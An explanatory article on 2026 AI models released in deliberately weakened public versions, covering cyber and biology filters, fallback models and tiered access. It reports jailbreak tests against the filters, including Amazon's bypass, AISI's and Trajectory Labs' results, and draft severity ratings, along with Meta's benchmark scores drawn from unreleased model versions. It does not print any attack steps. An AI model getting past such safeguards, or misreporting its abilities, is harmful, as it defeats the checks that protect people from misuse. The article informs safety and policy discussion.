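# Deliberately weakened public versions of AI models

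## What is a deliberately weakened public version, and how did the practice arise?

A deliberately weakened public version of an AI model is available to any customer, but its developer has chosen to make it less capable than a version it uses itself or offers to vetted customers. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the leading developers, each launched or announced such a version. They mainly held back cybersecurity skills, because a model that can help people find and repair flaws in a program can also help attackers find those flaws.

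The clearest case dates from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that they are the same underlying model, with one set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5. If asked to find and exploit a software flaw, Mythos 5 will use its full capabilities to try. When a customer sends Fable 5 the same request, a safety classifier (a separate AI system that reads the traffic) flags the subject, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic notifies the user of this handover, called a fallback. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions the two products performed effectively alike.

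The capability gap, meaning the difference in ability between the public version and the company's strongest model, may therefore be wide in one subject and almost zero in another. For the successors released in November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists scores of 74.6% for the public version and 75.3% for the restricted one on a test of scientific research tasks. The page lists only the restricted version's scores for cybersecurity.

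The differently named products are the same model with different limits on what users may ask. Even "Mythos 5" covers more than one configuration. Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners the model without the cyber filters, and planned to give it to selected biology researchers without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters still in place.

### How a company makes a model, and where it can weaken one

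Development begins with pretraining. The developer gathers text, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting what comes next in that text. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including French grammar, organic chemistry and the usual mistakes in C code. For Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that reports the model's tests and safeguards, lists public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, all cleaned and filtered. A developer who wants a model to lack knowledge of a subject can start with data filtering, which here means removing material on that subject before training.

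A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Post-training, which is further training on examples and feedback, turns it into an assistant and usually also teaches it to refuse certain requests. Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version without any safeguards and uses it for some of its tests of dangerous abilities. Testing such a version is useful because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Unlearning is a more drastic use of post-training, in which the developer trains the finished model further so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge or skill.

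Customers use the model plus a good deal of software around it. Classifiers scan requests or answers, monitoring systems track accounts over time, and identity checks determine who gets which settings. A company can change this software without retraining the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for model training, safeguards at the moment of use, monitoring after launch, and trusted access, which lifts some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. To limit cyber misuse, OpenAI combines safety training with automated monitors and offers more permissive models by invitation only.

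The developer of a large model can also train a smaller one to imitate its outputs, a technique known as distillation, and offer the smaller one to the public.

### The four kinds

These openings give four kinds of weakened version, which differ mainly in whether the public model still contains the skill and in what a user would notice.

| Kind | What the company changes | Is the skill still in the public model? | What the user sees |
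|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by filters | The software around the model | Yes | A refusal, or a notice that another model answered |
| Skill left out of or removed from the weights | The training data, or the weights after training | No, if the method worked | A poor answer on that subject |
| Smaller copy | The size of the model | In part | A model that is weaker at many things |
| Silently degraded | The quality of certain answers | Usually | An ordinary-looking answer |

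Trained refusals fit best in the top row because the model keeps the skill, even though they do involve the weights. The bottom row overlaps with the others because it is defined by concealment and could involve almost any mechanism. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on AI research work, which Anthropic soon made visible after protests. One product can thus be weakened openly for some subjects and secretly for another at the same time.

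Withholding a model differs from releasing a weakened version, because a withheld model has no public version. Mythos Preview was withheld from April 2026.

Companies also sell ordinary cheaper models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Customers who find Sol too weak can use Astra, so OpenAI isn't withholding the stronger model from them. The distinction is less clear at Anthropic, which recommends Claude Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday work. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on that model too, so the version everyone else gets is also a weakened one.

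Accidental loss of quality is the hardest of these for an outsider to distinguish from deliberate weakening. A fault in the software that runs a model can make its answers worse for a while, and a user who notices the decline has little way of knowing whether it was deliberate.

A gap between private and public versions can also arise when a developer strengthens the private one for particular tests and leaves the public one unchanged. Meta, for example, conceded that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of its Llama 4 model to raise benchmark scores, while the general version did not perform as well, as Fortune (2026) recalled in April. For a customer choosing a model by its published scores, the effect was much the same as if Meta had weakened the public version, because the scores came from a different version.

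### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

Commentators usually cite GPT-2 as the precedent. OpenAI unveiled this language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, because it could generate convincing fake news. In May the company began what it called a staged release, giving the public progressively larger versions while withholding the full model until November. By then the harms that OpenAI feared had not appeared, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that this was partly because alternatives were already available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staging had achieved much, since others could so easily replicate the work, but thought it might be useful as a precedent.

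For years, releasing a deliberately weakened public version was hardly an established practice. Developers settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it, and the safeguards became steadily more elaborate. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a paid interface and ChatGPT as a public product, while Meta let people download its LLaMA models. Models in this period commonly refused requests on dangerous subjects, but developers did not offer approved customers a stronger version of the same model.

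Anthropic went back to withholding a model on 7 April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. The system card attributes the decision not to release it largely to the model's cyber skills. In testing, it could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws nobody had previously reported) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A footnote adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous models, did not require the decision, so this was a judgement call, and another company with the same results might have decided differently.

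The results were much more concrete than anything OpenAI had offered in 2019. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. These are Anthropic's own figures, but maintainers of widely used free software, including Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel, had independently noticed that AI-generated bug reports had gone from worthless to serious. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted in this case.

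Instead of launching the model publicly, Anthropic gave it to organisations that would use it to secure their own and open-source software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 organisations had access in total, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, though The Decoder counts the 40 in addition to the eleven. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Part of the reasoning was that defenders had a limited head start. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Axios that other developers would have comparable models in six to 18 months. Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

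Anthropic meant to withhold Mythos-class models only temporarily. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less powerful Opus model, where a failure would do less harm, and then make Mythos-class models publicly available. It took that second step two months later with Fable 5.

### The releases since April 2026

OpenAI and Google adopted similar arrangements within the same half-year. Meta took a different course.

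- April 2026: Meta launched Muse Spark and kept it mainly inside its own products, having made its earlier models free to download. Fortune described it as primarily an in-house tool for the time being.
- Between April and June: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with blocks on risky cyber requests. OpenAI gave verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for jobs such as taking apart compiled software, according to Particle.news' *White House Weighs Controlled Mythos Access as OpenAI Launches Vetted Cyber Model*.
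- 9 June: Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It told Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, at some cost to legitimate work. Anthropic later suspended access to both models and then restored it. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, puts the withdrawal down to government directives. Versions numbered 5.1 followed before November.
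- 10 August: OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol with looser cyber limits, for vetted defenders. Many of them had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. On the same day Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported Meta's return to downloadable models.
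- 3 September: OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organisations that included members of Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. The version for ordinary subscribers, due within days, would refuse "advanced cybersecurity tasks", OpenAI told Fortune (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted.
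- 30 September: Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Vetted defenders got it first, without guardrails, through the company's Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were to follow once the company considered the model robust enough, as Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, explained.
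- 5 November: OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research, which Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, covered.
- 9 November: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model under two names. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version through verification programmes, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded.
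- 17 November: OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the newest Astra and Sol models.

Companies differ in how they separate the public version from the restricted one. Anthropic says that its two versions share one model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* calls GPT-5.6-Cyber a "cybersecurity-specific model", which suggests extra training as well as looser filters. OpenAI also offers defenders a tier called Daybreak Blue, which provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. Google's scheme also has tiers, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page reserves "Gemini for cyber" models for a subset of partners. Whether the public version is "weakened" or the restricted one "unlocked" depends partly on which version is taken as the baseline. Policy writers tend to start from the defenders' side and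 speak of differential access, a term that Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt apply to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's classifiers and can train it further. So a developer that wants the downloadable model to be weaker than the one it keeps for itself has to build the weakness into the weights or publish a smaller model. Meta has left both options open, because its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2 and not the model itself, a distinction that Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out.

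## How does a company block part of a public model, and do the blocks hold?

The filters on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building frontier AI models. The limit on frontier AI work was hidden at first. The skills remain in the model, so the scheme works only as well as the filters do. They have to catch dangerous requests, including disguised ones, without blocking too many harmless ones.

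### From request to fallback

Suppose a customer pastes a program into Fable 5 and asks for working code that exploits a flaw in it. While the model processes the text, a detector called a probe examines its activations, the numbers the model computes internally to produce an answer. The probe screens all traffic, which takes little extra computation because the model computes those numbers anyway. Anything that looks suspicious goes to a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise cyber misuse. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation.

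Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of prohibited cyber exchanges, variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most, and attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, because they make large-scale misuse possible.

The result of a block depends on how the customer reached the model. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically fall back to the latest Opus model and notify the user. Developers usually connect through the API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. By default, the developer's program receives a refusal and a category for the reason, but no answer. Developers can switch on automatic fallback or write their own code to try another model. So one product built on Fable 5 can return an answer from Opus 4.8 while another returns an error for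 the same question.

With the launch, Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who reach the model through another company's platform. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A filter that examines one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests, but the company may be able to find the attack later in the stored traffic. Staff can also use the records to find false alarms.

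### What the filters hold back

Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with the filters off, to show what the underlying model can do. It published no separate scores for Fable 5, the public version. In a mode that blocks flagged requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on these tests. With fallback switched on, the work goes to Opus 4.8, an older model, so that model's scores stand in for Fable 5's.

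| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5, filters off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw unaided and gain at least the power to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Climb the steps from a crash to full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Build a working exploit from known crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |

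Opus 4.8 has some milder cyber filters, so the last column may overstate what an ordinary Fable customer gets. Even so, the filters clearly withhold mostly the ability to turn a flaw into an attack. The two models differ greatly on that task but perform similarly at locating a flaw that someone has already described.

Anthropic recorded that Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, but on average only after 27 turns of work. The delay fits an observation by 10a Labs, one of the firms that attacked the filters for Anthropic. It found that the filters responded not only to risky keywords but also to the wider pattern of an operation, once enough pieces had appeared. Vals AI, an outside firm that benchmarks models, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

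The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated company networks, which gives some idea of what an attacker would gain if the filters failed completely. The model completed an attack on one of the networks in six of ten attempts. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it was already inside. The simulations had no human defenders, and no model had yet completed a version with some basic protections added, although Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 also failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts.

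### The safety margin and what it costs

People who defend computer systems routinely look for flaws in them, and the text of a request often doesn't reveal the motive. After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a security professional tries to break into a client's system with permission. The filters are meant to block both of these groups. Low-risk dual use includes looking for flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use includes debugging, installing patches and responding to a break-in.

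The filters could stop at the second group, but Anthropic deliberately set them to also catch a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls this extra band the safety margin. Because a request has to look very clearly safe to pass, a harmful one is less likely to slip by, and a user who fools the filter slightly may reach only the harmless material in the margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate people.

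Because harmful sessions are rare, a filter with such a margin wrongly flags many benign sessions for each harmful one it catches. In an invented example, 0.1% of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and the filter catches 99% of those but also flags 4% of the benign ones. It therefore catches 990 harmful sessions and wrongly flags 39,960 benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
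| Harmful sessions | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Benign sessions | 39,960 | 959,040 | 999,000 |
| All sessions | 40,950 | 959,050 | 1,000,000 |

The filter flags about 4.1% of all sessions, in line with the "less than 5%" that Anthropic reported for Fable 5. Only about 2.4% of the flagged sessions are harmful. Although the filter catches 99% of harmful sessions, it interrupts about 40 harmless sessions for every harmful one it stops. Catching the ten harmful sessions it misses would hardly change this ratio. Reducing false alarms would help more. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless sessions instead of 4%, about 14% of the flagged sessions would be harmful, which is still only about one in seven.

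The ten missed sessions are a different problem, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that stops one request will probably stop a near copy of it. But repeated attempts can still improve an attacker's odds, so a company would want to watch accounts over time as well as filter single conversations.

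Some defenders noticed at once that the filters were catching legitimate work. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response as a benign use that the filters are not supposed to block, so this was a false alarm even by the company's own standard. For people using the apps, an answer from Opus 4.8 is at least better than a refusal, but the fallback doesn't help developers whose programs receive only the block.

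### Checking the customer as well as the request

Anthropic said that legitimate high-risk dual-use work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authority. A classifier can't establish either from the conversation, because anybody can claim to have a client's permission. Anthropic said it would block this work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew were acting in good faith. In the meantime, it directed security professionals to Opus 4.8 through its trusted access program, the Cyber Verification Program.

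OpenAI also sorts its customers, from ordinary subscribers through the Daybreak Blue tier to the vetted users of its cyber models. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 can pass it to a weaker model, while GPT-6 Astra declines it by default. To serve vetted customers, Anthropic only has to remove filters, but OpenAI may also give its cyber models extra training, as its description of GPT-5.6-Cyber suggests. If so, removing the filters from OpenAI's ordinary model would not by itself produce the restricted version, and someone who got past the public model's limits would have less to gain.

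### Attempts to break the filters

Anthropic distinguishes between a task-specific jailbreak, which gets a model to complete one forbidden task, and a universal jailbreak, which unblocks most or all forbidden tasks in a subject. It worries more about universal jailbreaks because attackers can reuse them. The company expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it never promised that they were unbreakable. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The filters are meant to make an attack slow and difficult enough that Anthropic can notice it before it does much damage.

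At launch, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding weaknesses, without producing a universal jailbreak. Most of those hours went into a public contest, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with similar filters, so the result is only indirect evidence about Fable 5. They made about 100,000 attempts, and two succeeded, each on only one of the simpler tasks. A private contest targeted Fable 5 itself, and its 2,000 submissions produced no successful jailbreak. Anthropic notes that participants had no access to the API, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and that they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A well-equipped criminal group might not face those restrictions.

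AISI's test was more realistic because its staff attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber filters. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single offensive cyber questions, such as how to find and exploit flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to finish a long one, though they were still working on the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. AISI warned against using these times to compare the filters' robustness with that of others, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new setting. Still, the test shows that attackers can get single answers much sooner than complete operations, which is better for defenders than the reverse as long as single answers are of little use to an attacker.

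Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, had the most serious success on a specific task. It got Opus 4.8, with filters very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The approach had worked on an earlier version of the filters, and adapting it to the launch version took five days. Trajectory Labs spent about five more days trying a different technique, which yielded some single answers but no universal jailbreak. Other testers had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. An unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This last result suggests that the filters hold against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it provides little evidence about people who can invent new ones.

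Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and gave it up to 400 turns to complete each of a set of short cyber tasks. It completed 73% of them when the target was Opus 4.7 and 57% when it was Opus 4.8, both with their ordinary filters, but 5% when it was Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness. Because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same, the results suggest that the new filters are much harder to get past than the old ones, at least for an attacker of that skill.

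None of this testing covers theft, which would give the thief the model without its filters. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the unfiltered biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

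Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, found a way around the filters that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. US officials learned of the researchers' report, and on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the government responded by placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether abroad or inside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

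Johnson, a CyberScoop reporter, wrote that Amazon's claim to have jailbroken the model had alarmed the Trump administration. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and Fable would return to general release. By Sacks's account, then, the government objected to a fault that Anthropic could repair and had not ruled out a public version of a Mythos-class model.

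Anthropic argued in its defence that the bypass had opened up only one behaviour inside the safety margin, involving routine defensive work, and none of the skills that set Mythos 5 apart. When it repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

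This is a strong argument that the bypass could have done little harm. If a much weaker model that anyone can use writes the same code, an attacker gains almost nothing by tricking Fable 5 into writing it. It is a weaker defense of the filters, which had failed to stop something they were set to stop. An official who heard only that Amazon had got past them within days of the launch could reasonably have wondered what else would get through. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, but the comparison with other models comes from Anthropic's own tests.

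The repair was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the new filters and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the controls. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

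The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Tom's Hardware made the more basic objection that the classifier targets the reported prompt but leaves the ability in the model, and that a safeguard of the same kind had already failed, which caused the ban. The objection describes the classifier correctly, and it applies to any filter. How much it matters depends on whether other people can find new ways around the filter faster than Anthropic can block them, which can't be estimated from a 99% success rate against one known technique.

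The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, told CyberScoop that lifting the controls was good news. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. As part of the settlement or alongside it, Anthropic promised to give government testers more access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

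### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed partly because they had no common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software and decide which to fix first.

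The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things and adds up the results:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
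- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if the developer can't fix the problem quickly, but they can't lower it.

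Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would rate zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By this logic Amazon's finding would seem to rate CJS-0, since weaker public models could do all of it. The incident that took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks would therefore count as informational on a scale that Anthropic proposed on the day the controls ended. Measuring a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's powers is sensible, and Amazon is helping to draft the scale. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, and the scale addresses only one of the two concerns the episode raised. It rates what gets past the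 filter, so a filter could start letting more through without the ratings rising, if rival models improved quickly enough.

### Looser filters since July

After restoring Fable 5 with a stricter cyber filter, Anthropic spent the following months narrowing its blocks, starting with biology. At launch it had blocked almost all biology questions, partly because it was less sure than before about what the model could do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, teams of biologists worked with the model on defending rice against an engineered fungus, and two of the three teams of generalists outperformed all three teams that included plant disease specialists.

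Harmful and helpful biology are also hard to separate. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A precise filter would have delayed the public version by weeks or months, so the company launched with a crude one and refined it afterwards. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked a range of experts to comment, and retrained the classifier.

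The 7 August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolbook biology now mostly get Fable 5's own answer. Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), and Anthropic concedes that the public version still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The large drop therefore reflects how many ordinary questions the first filter had been catching, and a working virologist would have noticed little change. Anthropic later set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists the Mythos version with filters designed for professional research.

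Claude Opus 5, which came out between Fable 5's return and the biology update, costs half as much as Fable 5 and comes close to it in general ability. Anthropic expected its cyber filters to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. They let customers look for flaws in source code but block penetration testing, exploit generation, and scanning compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic associates more with malicious users. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic justifies the lighter filtering on the grounds that the model comes close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remains far behind at exploiting them.

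Fable 5.1 then moved partly in the same direction. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters than with Fable 5. Better detection explains only part of this drop, which Anthropic presents in *Made with Fable 5.1* as a reduction in false alarms. The company also now allows customers to use the public version to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. A few months earlier, Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass for work that was mostly finding flaws.

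Anthropic also relaxed its rule on stored data. It is introducing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable 5.1 with no retention, so Anthropic will have no 30-day record for those customers to check for attacks spread over many requests.

The filters became looser while the model behind them became more dangerous. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Cheaper models are also catching up. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi judged Opus 5 closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on dangerous tasks, even though Anthropic had avoided training it on cyber work. He argued that keeping a model smaller and leaving out such training would only help for a while. This may be why flagged cyber requests to Fable 5.1 still went to Opus 4.8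 in Anthropic's benchmark tests, while biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, since a fallback offers no protection if the second model can do the dangerous task too.

Before release, the filters on Fable 5.1 faced attacks from two outside organisations and from Gray Swan's automated tests. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. That finding covers only the top level of its severity scale, and a jailbreak one level down would still be serious.

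## Can a dangerous skill be kept out of a model, and does it stay out?

Because classifiers offer no protection once someone has stolen or downloaded the weights, developers have also tried to make the model itself less capable. They can filter the training data, give the model no practice at dangerous tasks, or use unlearning on the finished model. These methods have worked much better on specialised facts, such as how a particular virus spreads, than on skills that overlap with ordinary work, such as finding bugs in a program.

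### Leaving out practice

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at long tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. In ordinary programming, the task might be to fix a bug, with the score based on the software's tests. For cybersecurity, developers can use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and read a hidden piece of text. A developer who leaves out these challenges gives the model no direct practice at hacking, although it will still have learned something about hacking in pretraining.

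Anthropic tried to hold back cyber skills in Claude Opus 4.7, which it released about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these skills during training, meaning to lower them while leaving other abilities alone. It gave no details of the method in the announcement. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although the new model was more capable overall. That is consistent with a successful reduction, but outsiders can't tell how much the effort contributed without a copy of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way for comparison.

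With the next two Opus models, Anthropic took a simpler course. It intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, or Opus 5, released on 24 July, on cyber tasks, Anthropic said at the second launch. Both improved at them anyway. With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 had built a working Firefox exploit in 1.2% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%, though Anthropic found the two roughly equal on OSS-Fuzz. Opus 5 improved far more. Anthropic compared it with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, again without filters:

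| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which it built a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success on nine multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

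The OSS-Fuzz results fit Anthropic's view that Opus 5 lags mainly at exploiting flaws, although 4 and 13 complete exploits are small numbers for a test with about 830 starting points. The Firefox results are firmer evidence of the same gap. On ExploitBench, however, Opus 5 produced three quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5, and about 50 times as many as Opus 4.8, which was released only eight weeks earlier. By that measure, Opus 5 had much of the exploitation skill that Anthropic had declined to teach it.

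AISI also saw little difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 when it ran an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated company networks. Opus 5 completed the simpler attack in eight of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in six of ten. On the better protected network, Opus 5 got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. AISI builds common weaknesses into these networks, such as outdated software and reused credentials, so an attacker can get a long way without inventing new exploits. The skill that Opus 5 lacks may therefore matter least against badly secured targets.

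Opus 5 found at least a crash on slightly more of the OSS-Fuzz targets than Mythos Preview (79.4% against 76.7%) and scored slightly higher overall on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview was still better at producing working exploits, with 12 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz against 4, and working Firefox exploits in 70.8% of attempts against 52.4%. Even so, about fifteen weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic was selling a model that had no cyber training and was about as good at finding flaws.

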